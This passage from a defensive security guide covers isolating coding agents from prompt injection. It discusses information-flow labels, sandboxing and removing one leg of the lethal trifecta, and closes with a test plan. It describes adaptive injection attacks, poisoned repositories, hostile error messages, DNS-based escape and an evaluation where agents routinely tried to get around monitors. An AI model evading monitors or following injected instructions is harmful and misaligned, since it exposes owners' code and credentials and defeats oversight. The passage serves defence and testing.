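Twenty yes-or-no questions about the same hostile issue let its author choose among 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of answers, so a policy should limit the total bits per issue as well as the size of each answer. No such format is large enough for a patch, which is free text. The AgentDojo results for FIDES don't measure this method, because Costa and colleagues left the enforced formats out of that test after finding that most of the tasks didn't need them.

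### Isolated execution

If the tests run on a fresh machine with only the public library and no network connection, the tracker's worst-case assumption does much less harm. The tests could have read only public files, so their output may go to anyone, and they could have changed only a copy that the company will discard. Isolation makes the labels more precise and also blocks the network connections that the tracker can't detect.

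The patch that leaves the machine is still untrusted, and tests that need a live service will fail. If the company uses a second fixer for bugs inside the private product, all output from that fixer's machine has to stay private, including error messages a maintainer might want to quote to the customer.

### Products that use labels

| Product | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Removes items below a minimum trust level, and restricts flows from private to public repositories | Available; filtering is on by default for public repositories |
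| GitHub's MCP server | Adds integrity and confidentiality labels to tool results | Optional; another program has to enforce them |
| GitHub Copilot's command-line agent | Keeps a label for the context and checks some GitHub tools against it | Experimental and off by default |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Provides FIDES, with hidden variables and a quarantined model | Experimental and optional |

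FIDES lowers the agent's label as the agent reads. GitHub Agentic Workflows, as GitHub Next describes it, instead uses the agent's labels as fixed limits, and a small program checks each item against them. The agent may read an item only if the item is trusted enough and the agent is cleared for the item's private sources. It may write only to places that are cleared for everything the agent is cleared to read. An untrusted issue can't lower the agent's label, because the agent never receives the issue.

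GitHub Next designed the program that compares labels and enforces the rules to work without interpreting the labels. A separate component for each data source assigns them, so GitHub can add a source such as the issue tracker Jira without changing that program. This should keep the program small enough to review thoroughly, but it moves the risk to the components that assign labels.

Microsoft's two experimental products are less complete. Copilot's command-line agent applies its checks only to selected GitHub tools and doesn't yet support other MCP servers. In the Agent Framework, developers label each data source themselves, and by default a tool without a label counts as trusted and public. If a developer connected a customer database and forgot the label, an agent could read a customer's record and post it publicly without breaking any rule. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled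 tools should count as untrusted instead. It should make that change, but the leak would still be possible unless unlabelled data also counted as private.

### Labels for the company's agent

The company's applier and merge review already treat the fixer's patches as untrusted, so a tracker that gave them an integrity label would only add a prompt before each push.

The audience rule is useful if a maintainer adds the private repository to the fixer's session to solve a difficult bug. As soon as the agent opened a private file, the rule would block it from posting comments or pushing, and the maintainer would see why.

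For now, the company can get most of this from GitHub Agentic Workflows by leaving the restrictions on private-to-public flows turned on. If it connects other tools, it should label each one before first use and treat any unlabelled tool as both untrusted and private.

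## Choosing which capability to give up

The company can now use its lists of what strangers can write, what its agent can reach and how data can leave to decide which part of the lethal trifecta to remove. The choice depends on the job, because an agent that sorts public issues has to read strangers' text and an agent that repairs the private product has to read private code. Whichever part it removes, the company still has to limit what the agent can change.

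### Four common jobs

| Job | Leg to remove | What breaks | Partial substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting public issues | Private data | The agent can't tell whether employees already know about a bug | A public list of known bugs |
| Fixing a bug in private code | The way out | Installing packages mid-task, reading live web pages, tests that contact a service | Packages installed beforehand and cached web search |
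| Upgrading a private product's dependencies | The way out, while private code is present | Packages that download more files when they install or run | A separate download step and an internal mirror |
| Reviewing a stranger's library | Private data, and usually the way out too | The agent can't see how the library would fit into the product | A written description of the functions the company needs |

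An agent that sorts issues has to apply labels and perhaps post comments, so it keeps the ability to send data out. A token that covers only the public repository removes its access to private data. The company should also give the agent a fixed list of labels that leaves out any label another agent treats as approval.

**Fixing private code.** Blocking the agent's network access is more dependable than trying to remove untrusted content. Even if an employee wrote the bug report, the agent will still read package documentation and test output, which strangers partly write. The patch goes to the private repository, where only employees can read it.

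The agent can still look things up without live web access. By default, Codex searches an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, so a search doesn't send a request to an attacker's site. OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted, and Codex switches to live search when the user gives it full access. For tests that must log in to a service, Willison suggests credentials for a non-production account with a strict spending limit. OpenAI recommends keeping the secret in a proxy outside the agent's machine. Both measures limit the loss of credentials, but neither protects the source code the agent has open.

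**Upgrading dependencies.** An agent that does this whole job reads strangers' release notes, downloads their code and runs it next to private code. The company can instead divide the work between two sessions. An agent with no private code reads the release notes and proposes versions, and ordinary software copies those versions to the internal mirror. A second session installs them and runs the tests. It has the private code but can contact only the mirror, so a malicious package that runs there can read the product's code but has nowhere to send it.

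That protects only the session. If a maintainer merges the upgrade, the same package runs on employees' laptops and in production, where the network is open. Someone still has to decide whether to trust the new version, and waiting a week or two before adopting it gives other people time to discover a problem.

In the AI Now Institute's demonstration, coding agents reviewing a library ran an attacker's program. The review should therefore happen on a disposable machine that contains only the library and can contact only the model provider. A hijacked agent can still report that the library is safe, and an employee who installs it on that advice gives the attacker the access that the isolation was meant to prevent. The company can follow up on the problems the agent finds, but should treat a clean report as weak evidence that the library is safe.

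### Splitting work across sessions

Meta's Rule of Two would let the company spread the three properties over separate sessions. A coding agent needs more than a fresh context window, because saved notes, edited files, Git configuration and disk snapshots can carry an attacker's text or code into the next session.

Splitting is safe when the sessions share no credentials and no storage that the agent can write to, and when ordinary software checks everything that passes between them. In the dependency example, only a list of package names and version numbers should pass, and software can confirm that each one exists in the public registry. An attacker may still get a bad version onto the list, but can't use the list to give the next session instructions. Anything the private session produces must go only to people allowed to read the private code.

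People can undo the split without noticing. If a maintainer copies the public session's summary into the private session because it looks useful, the private session receives a stranger's text under the maintainer's name.

### Meta's one-way switch

*Agents Rule of Two* also allows an agent's access to change during a session. The agent starts with internet access and no access to internal systems. Software later makes a one-way switch that disables communication and opens the internal systems. This lets the agent keep what it learned online, which a new session would lose.

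Suppose a parsing bug affects both the company's product and several open-source projects. The agent reads the public discussions first. When the agent is ready to write the fix, the harness cuts off its network access and then gives it a copy of the private repository.

By that point a hostile comment may already control the agent, and the switch doesn't remove the comment from the prompt. Meta leaves out the details and tells readers to concentrate on breaking the path from untrusted input through private data to the outside. For a coding agent, that seems to require the following:

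- Software outside the agent's machine makes the switch, so the agent can't reverse it.
- The switch closes every outbound channel before any private data arrives. That includes GitHub tools, live search, images in the agent's window, and connections that a background program opened earlier.
- The network stays closed until the company discards the machine, because a planted program could wait for it to return.
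- The agent can edit only its own copy of the code, and a person reviews the patch before it reaches the private repository.

The last condition is needed because an agent that can't send anything out but can push to the product is still dangerous.

Codex cloud has a similar switch, but its setup phase has access to both the network and the secrets. No model is running during setup, so a hostile issue can't redirect it, but a malicious package could send the secrets out. Meta's order would prevent this by supplying the secrets only after the network had closed.

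### What closing the network costs

Anthropic reports that people who adopted auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Because they chose to adopt it and Anthropic doesn't describe the comparison group, some of the difference may come from the kind of developer who tries new features early. The figure also measures the benefit of fewer interruptions, which a company can get on a machine with no network, so it isn't an estimate of how much productivity a company would lose by giving up a capability.

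*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) provides better evidence, though it addresses a different question. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, with network access only to the model. Claude Opus 5.5 fixed between 93.1% and 95.1% of 391 tasks, depending on the harness, and 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest. A much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, fixed 66.6% to 71.5% of a slightly larger version of the 391-task set. A strong model can evidently fix most bugs of this kind without the internet.

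The result somewhat overstates how well agents work offline, because Liu and Han dropped eight tasks that need a public web service to verify, and the models may have seen some of the public fixes in training. There is also no clean online result for comparison. In early runs with web access, agents fetched the project's actual fix from GitHub in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials, so Liu and Han discarded them.

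*GameLogicBench* (2026) found the same problem on tasks taken from existing repositories. With the network open, four of its five configurations retrieved the original source code and scored higher than in their sealed runs. When agents score lower on a benchmark without a network, part of the drop may therefore come from losing the chance to copy the answer. The company's own bugs usually have no published answer.

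Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured the cost of narrowing the network. They tested 12 combinations of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, at three levels of restriction. The strictest level had a 205-domain allowlist, a mostly read-only file system and no administrator rights. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, average success was:

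- 72.5% with no restrictions
- 66.9% without administrator rights
- 65.1% at the strictest level

Removing the agents' administrator rights accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost, and the allowlist and other restrictions together accounted for the other 1.8. The seven remaining tasks became impossible, but only one of them because of a blocked domain alone. These figures are averages, and individual models differed widely. Across all 89 tasks, the loss ranged from 7.1 points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5, and Grok 4.5 kept its success rate up by spending 167% more per task.

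Davidovich and colleagues measured how much these restrictions hinder agents but didn't test how well they stop attacks. Their allowlist is based on the default for Claude Code's cloud version, which permits package registries and GitHub, so data could still leave. Their figures are for limited outbound access, and blocking it entirely would probably hinder agents more on tasks that download tools.

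How much the agents' success fell depended on whether the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest rules. On the 50 tasks where it did, success barely changed (73.8% to 71.8%). On the other 32, which needed a different solution, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The company can make a similar prediction by repeating twenty of its developers' past bug fixes, with their tests, on the sealed machine. If most of them work, the agent will probably lose little by working there.

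### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers the same trade as a ChatGPT setting, Lockdown Mode, which removes many of the features that let ChatGPT act on its own. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the mode, which came to business plans in February and to personal accounts in June. It limits web browsing to cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the mode also turns off agent mode and deep research, stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis, and may keep images out of its answers.

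The mode leaves the other two capabilities in place. ChatGPT can still use its memory of the user and any uploaded files, and a hostile instruction in a cached page can still distort an answer. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode prevents data from leaking, and a user can turn it off for a single chat.

OpenAI advises administrators of workplaces that connect ChatGPT to other apps not to let an app write anything unless they can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result. An attacker can see a comment on a public GitHub issue, so an organisation that followed this advice would have blocked the route used in *GitLost*.

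Lockdown Mode doesn't change network access in Codex. OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on the setting that allows this access, and says it will remove such labels once its safeguards are good enough for general use. Data can still leak after a capability is deliberately restricted. Check Point found that ChatGPT's web page previews let data out in Lockdown Mode until OpenAI fixed them in September (The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026)).

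### Does a leg have to go?

Willison argues that only removing a capability reliably prevents data theft, because in security "99% is a failing grade". A classifier's average catch rate on a fixed set of attacks is a poor guide to how well it will stop an attacker who can choose which attack to use. If the agent has no private data, or no way to send it out, preventing theft doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

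His example of a package whose test instructions call for a malicious helper program shows why attacks are hard to recognize. The user asked for the tests, and many real projects need to download a helper to run them. The harmful code is inside the helper, which neither the agent nor the classifier has read.

Anthropic compares auto mode with what developers do now. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all permission checks switched off, so for many users the alternative to a classifier is no review. Thariq Shihipar, who works at Anthropic, based his remark about "defeating the lethal trifecta" on 720 failed test attacks. His colleague Cat Wu said almost everyone at the company uses auto mode.

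A classifier can also stop harm that involves no attacker. In one internal case, a report failed to upload to a company drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. Removing untrusted content wouldn't have helped, since nobody had planted anything.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't directly address the package example, but its point about the human contractor in the phishing exercise applies, since a developer who followed the package's instructions would also run the helper. This comparison doesn't justify relying on the classifier, because a company can run the agent on a machine with nothing for the helper to steal, and few developers would accept working on such a machine.

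Anthropic's supporters could also point out that blocking a capability depends on software, and software has flaws, as both Lockdown Mode and Cowork's proxy did. But fixing a flaw in a proxy stops every attack that relies on that flaw, while a classifier that misjudges one disguised request may misjudge the next for a different reason.

Willison and Anthropic differ more in tone than in substance. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, and says he gets enormous value from running coding agents with as few restrictions as possible. Anthropic says auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its finding that testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands seems to undercut that advice, but someone who checks a few important changes a week is probably less fatigued than a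 tester on their fiftieth prompt.

The remaining disagreement is about which attacker to plan for. Auto mode is probably good enough for a hobby project on a machine with no valuable credentials. The company should plan for a determined attacker, because anyone who gets a backdoor into its library also reaches its customers. The offline results suggest that it would lose little on ordinary bugs by removing one capability.

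Another reason Willison gives for enforcing the limits outside the agent is that he has seen how good the newest models are at getting through firewalls when their instructions appear to come from a credible source.

### The finished example

The public session gives up access to private data, while the session for the private product gives up the ability to send data out. A maintainer connects the two manually.

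| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of issues | The agent goes through all of them | A maintainer names each one |
| Reading the issue | The agent that writes the code | A model with no tools, which fills in a form |
| Machine | The maintainer's laptop | A fresh machine, discarded after the task |
| Private data in reach | The private repository, login keys and cloud credentials | None |
| Network | Open | The internal package mirror and the model provider |
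| Commands | Approval prompts and saved rules | A sandbox and auto mode, with no rules that allow interpreters |
| Writing to GitHub | The agent, wherever the maintainer can | Ordinary software, which opens one draft pull request |
| Merging | Possibly the maintainer who started the task | A different maintainer approves |
| Bugs in the private product | The same session | A separate offline session, whose patches go only to the private repository |
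| Worst result of a hostile issue | Stolen product code and cloud credentials, and a backdoor in the library | A backdoor in a plausible patch that the reviewer misses |

The maintainers take on the work of choosing issues, restating reports that don't fit the form, running any test that needs a live service, and rewriting a fix by hand when it has to move from the private product to the public library. If one of these tasks takes more time than the agent saves, the company should stop using the agent for that kind of bug before it considers giving the agent more access.

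## Testing the design against attackers who adapt

The company's finished design relies partly on hard limits that software enforces and partly on the judgment of models and reviewers. A tester can check a hard limit by trying to cross it. Judgment fails only some of the time, so the tester has to estimate how often it fails, and that estimate depends heavily on whether the attackers in the test can learn from failed attempts.

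### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The usual way to measure a defence is to collect attacks that have worked elsewhere, run them all and count the successes. This tests only fixed attacks, but a real attacker can rewrite an attempt that fails. They can do this where the company can't see, because anyone can install the same coding agent, copy the public library and try new versions until something works.

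Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. The researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, mainly using programs that propose an attack, score how close it came to working and build the next attempt on the best so far. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people. The adapted attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences.

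Two of the defences change only the prompt: Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The AgentDojo benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against them, but a search program that revised its attacks succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injections, adaptive search raised the attack success rate from 2% to 96%. It also got past three of four injection detectors more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time.

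On a subset of cases that both attempted, the search program broke 69% and the human attackers together broke all of them. A defence that withstands an automated attacker may therefore still fail against a patient person.

The study gave its attackers advantages that a stranger filing issues wouldn't have. For example, the search program received the detectors' confidence scores, and the researchers set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. An outsider can still get much of the same feedback by practising at home. The study also used older models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. All twelve defences rely on how a model behaves, so the results aren't evidence against a sandbox or a narrow token.

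Adaptive search still finds weaknesses in newer models, at least for jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. AI4I (2026), the Italian research institute behind the attack software, reports that the strongest method succeeded on 11.5% of requests against Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Claude Fable 5. These figures don't transfer directly to repositories, because a jailbreak comes from the user, but they show that a model that rarely fails against ordinary attacks can fail more often under adaptive search.

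### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The strongest published result for a current product is still the Trajectory Labs evaluation, in which all 720 attacks on Claude Code in auto mode failed. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios, which Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as stolen data, fraud or phished credentials. The counts below are calculated from the success rates Anthropic published, assuming each model faced all 720 attempts.

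| Agent and setting | Success rate | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, each in auto mode | 0% | 0 of 720 per model |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average | 2 of 2,160 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

Even without auto mode (second row), the Claude models resisted nearly every attack, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The test is therefore good evidence that the models resist these attacks, but very weak evidence about how much auto mode helps. Codex's reviewer had more attacks left to stop, and successful attacks fell by about 70% with it on.

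Every model in the table also faced the same fixed set of attacks. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the table, and nobody revised them after they failed against the newer models. Attacks tuned to one Claude model might carry over better to its successors than to a competitor's model, which makes Claude's result more impressive. But that result doesn't show how well Opus 5 would resist attacks optimised against it with the same effort.

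Two other details limit the comparison between companies. Trajectory Labs gave both agents its own browser tools, so the test left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

### What zero successes can show

Zero successes in a test don't mean that the true rate is zero. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

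p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The answer depends on what counts as an independent attempt. Ten runs of one scenario use the same attack on the same model, so they will tend to succeed or fail together.

| What counts as independent | n | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance that at least one of 100 new attacks works at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run | 720 | 0.42% | 34% |
| Only the scenarios | 72 | 4.1% | 98% |

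The truth is probably between the two rows, and a cautious company should use the second for planning. The last column is a worst case that the data don't rule out, not a forecast. Both bounds assume that future attacks resemble the 72 scenarios.

### One attempt and a hundred

Anthropic reports that, on a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. A company that looked only at the single-attempt figure would underestimate a persistent attacker's chance of success by a factor of roughly 50 to 60.

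Repetition alone would produce much of that increase. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The measured figure is lower, which is surprising for an attacker who learns. One explanation is that a few scenarios are fairly easy to break and the rest are nearly impossible, so repeated attempts soon break the easy ones and then gain little.

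Rounding could also explain the gap. A true single-attempt rate of 0.05% would round to 0.1% and give about 4.9% after 100 independent attempts. These numbers therefore can't show how much the attacker gained by adapting. They do show that the number of attempts matters, so any quoted success rate should include it.

### An attack from outside the set

In August 2026, Johann Rehberger reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that an attack outside the 72 scenarios ran the attacker's code in three or four of five attempts, depending on the variant. With so few attempts, three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%, but even 15% is far above both bounds in the table.

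People disagree about whether this was prompt injection. Rehberger says it was. Willison (2026) first presented it as a prompt injection result, then accepted a reader's objection that the model never followed a malicious instruction. He now calls it a "confused environment attack", in which an agent's environment makes a reasonable action harmful. On that view, the attack doesn't contradict the Trajectory Labs result, which tested something else. The distinction matters for interpreting the benchmark, but the harm to a company whose agent has run an attacker's program is the same either way.

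Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that Anthropic considers the behaviour to be working as designed. According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic regards auto mode as a best-effort convenience, and the real boundary as operating-system isolation combined with limits on network access. This is sound advice, though it fits awkwardly with a prominently published figure of zero.

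An agent can also work around a monitor when no attacker is involved. Crosley describes EvasionBench, a September 2026 benchmark of 50 tasks that each require an operation the monitor forbids. The agents knew they were being monitored. Given three tries per task, they attempted to get around the monitor on up to 98% of tasks, and the highest success rate was 88%. A tester should therefore let the agent keep trying after a refusal, as it would in real use.

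### Poisoned repositories

Two papers from October 2026 apply adaptive or live attacks to coding agents. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a program that hides harmful code in a copy of a real project and gives a target agent an ordinary task there. If the agent notices the code, the program uses the agent's record of what gave the code away to write new versions, in up to three rounds of four versions each. The study assumes that the attacker can already alter files in the project, as does *Beyond the Payload*, which found that the assigned task strongly affects an attack's success.

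The researchers started with 136 clean projects, 34 for each of four agents. An attack succeeded only if software could verify the harm, for example by finding planted fake secrets in the attacker's mailbox. Overall, the program succeeded in 71.6% of cases:

- 64.7% against Claude Code with Opus 4.8
- 73.1% against Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna
- 73.8% against OpenClaw with GLM-5.2
- 75.0% against DeepSeek's agent with V4-Flash

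Attacks on DeepSeek's agent succeeded far more often when the attacker used feedback. A single attempt with the code placed at random stole secrets in 2.9% of projects and destroyed files in none. The full method, which also chose the location and reused what had worked on earlier projects, stole secrets in 76.5% and destroyed files in 44.1%. A company that tested only the single attempts would have concluded that the agent was nearly safe.

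| Harm | Success when tuned to the target agent | Share of successful attacks that also worked on other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets sent out | 56% | 59% |
| Files destroyed | 55% | 63% |
| Security settings altered | 79% | 44% |
| Backdoor added | 96% | 36% |

The last column covers only attacks that had already succeeded once, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. Even with that advantage, backdoors tuned to one agent worked on another 36% of the time, compared with 96% when the program could revise them for its target. For theft and destruction, reused attacks succeed often enough that an attacker may not need to adapt them.

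The choice of model affected attack success more than the software around it did. When Yang and colleagues kept the attacks fixed and swapped the model inside one agent, the average success rate changed by 22 to 31 percentage points. Running the same model in a different agent changed it by at most 9.1 points. Opus 4.8 was consistently the most resistant of the four main models. When the researchers replayed all 384 successful projects against Claude Code with the newer Opus 5, about a quarter still worked.

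That is far from zero of 720, but Trajectory Labs tested whether a model would follow hostile instructions, while Yang and colleagues tested whether it would notice hostile code in a project it was running. The second test is closer to the risk the company faces from a dependency or a contribution it merged.

The company's disposable machine already limits the damage from theft and destruction, but a backdoor leaves the machine as part of the patch. The company therefore relies on its reviewer to catch backdoors, the attack that worked most often.

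### Hostile error messages

*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can't change the repository but controls a live service the agent uses, such as a server the tests contact. When the agent runs a test, the service returns an error that recommends a harmful step as the fix. The researchers built the same small to-do application in four programming languages and used it to test ten kinds of attack, from reading credentials to installing an unwanted package. All secrets were fake, and all outside destinations were local stand-ins.

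Attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%) on a simple research agent tested with five models. Commercial agents did better, but attacks still succeeded in 61.3% of trials on Codex with GPT-5.4 mini and 58.7% on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models are well behind the current ones, and the to-do application used in the tests is much simpler than most companies' software, so the percentages may not hold for a newer agent on a real project.

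The comparison between delivery routes is more likely to last. Fu and colleagues gave the research agent identical hostile text in three places for three of the attacks:

| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A document in the project | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log related to the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error returned by the service the agent had just called | 93.3% | 97.8% |

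A test that plants hostile text only in a README could miss the most dangerous route. The company's fixer can't contact outside services, which removes most of this risk, but the risk returns when a maintainer runs a live-service test with another agent.

Fu and colleagues made a small change to three attacks that the commercial agents Codex and Claude Code had mostly blocked, describing the same harmful action in less explicit language. On Codex, the attack success rate rose from 13.3% to 73.3% for one attack, and from zero to 46.7% and 33.3% for the other two. On Claude Code, it rose from zero to 40% for all three. The agents had apparently been reacting partly to suspicious wording rather than to the action itself.

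Warnings in the agent's instructions didn't solve the problem either. With a general warning about unsafe error messages, attacks still succeeded in 94.7% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% on GPT-5.4 mini. A detailed list of forbidden actions cut those figures to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of matched legitimate requests. Any test of a defence should also measure how much legitimate work it blocks, because an agent that refuses every request would stop every attack.

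### The company's test plan

The company should start testing by assuming that an attacker already controls the agent. Anthropic similarly advises developers of such systems to limit the agent's environment first and then work on the model's behaviour. Testing in this order saves money because the first stage needs no clever attacks and can show that a measured hijacking rate matters less than it seems.

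The first stage checks the hard limits. The tester replaces the model with a short program that requests forbidden actions, so the results don't depend on whether a model refuses. The program should use every tool the agent has, not only the shell. The tests should run in a separate GitHub organisation with the same settings as the real one, fake secrets, and a company-owned server standing in for the attacker's.

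| Limit | What the stand-in program attempts | Evidence that the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private code | Read a marker file in the private repository | GitHub refuses the request |
| Credentials on the machine | Find a planted secret, and any real one that works elsewhere | The search finds neither on the fixer's machine |
| Network | Contact the company's test server, directly and through a name lookup | The server and the domain's logs record nothing |
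| Package mirror | Upload a file | The mirror refuses it |
| Staged writes | Submit a patch that edits a workflow, and one for another repository | The applier rejects both |
| Main branch | Push directly, and merge without a second maintainer | GitHub blocks both |
| Fresh machine | Leave a file for the next session | The next session can't find it |
| Stopping a run | Keep working after a maintainer cancels it | The machine stops and the token no longer works |

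The tester should look for leaked data at the server that would receive it, because an agent's own account of what it did may be wrong. Each network test also needs a run with the network deliberately open, to confirm that the server records a leak when one occurs. If it records nothing in that run, an empty log in the real test isn't evidence that the data was blocked.

Name lookups need particular care. Crosley describes a September 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent used them to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor raised its alert about twelve minutes after a lookup got a response, and OpenAI said that either of two new blocking controls would have prevented the access. An alert that late can't prevent a leak that has already happened.

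The last row of the table covers a problem Rehberger observed in a few of his runs, where Claude noticed the hostile program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. The company therefore needs a way to end a session from outside. It should also set a spending limit, since Fu and colleagues kept agents repeating a failed test until they used about 2,000 times as many tokens as the normal task.

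If any of these tests fails, the company should fix the limit before continuing. One failure is enough, and no success rate is needed.

The second stage measures how often the agent's judgment fails. The company can start with *CodeIPI*, a ready-made set from the UK government's collection of AI evaluations. It contains 35 tasks with planted injections and 10 harmless tasks, and runs them in a container with fake secrets and no network. It is an easy way to notice that an update has made the agent worse. Because the tasks are fixed, it can't show that the agent would withstand an attacker who keeps trying.

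Two or three people should attack the company's own agent. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human attackers exactly how the defences work. The attackers should write issues, alter a test dependency and try to influence the reader's form, revising each attempt after it fails. The company records how many attempts each scenario took and counts an attack as successful if the harmful change appeared in the patch. Separate runs on clean copies show how often the agent makes odd changes without an attack and how many ordinary bugs it still fixes.

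A small company can't establish a very low attack success rate this way. To support a claim that fewer than 5% of attacks succeed, it would need to try 59 different attacks without a success, and for 1% it would need 299. Repeating the same attack doesn't count. The results are still useful for comparing two settings or finding a weakness nobody had thought of.

The company should also test its reviewers, since the design relies on them to catch subtle backdoors. If the maintainers have agreed to drills, a colleague can occasionally add a harmless but unjustified change to a test patch, with merging disabled, and record whether the reviewer questions it. Suppose one in twenty hostile reports leads to a backdoor in a patch, and reviewers miss half of those backdoors. One hostile report in forty would then succeed, so an attacker who sent forty would have about a 64% chance of at least one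 success. The real chance could be higher, because an attacker will choose the changes that reviewers find hardest to spot.

The first stage is a script, so the company can run it after every update to the agent, the sandbox or GitHub's settings. Updates do change these limits. For example, according to Crosley, Claude Code 2.1.257 fixed a blocklist that had missed an alternative spelling of a site's name. The company should run the second stage, which takes people's time, whenever it changes models, because newer or larger models aren't reliably safer. In Yang and colleagues' tests, replayed attacks succeeded less often against GLM-5.3 (28.4%) than against GLM-5.2 (55.7%), but more often against DeepSeek's V4-Pro (61.4%) than against the smaller V4-Flash (53.6%).
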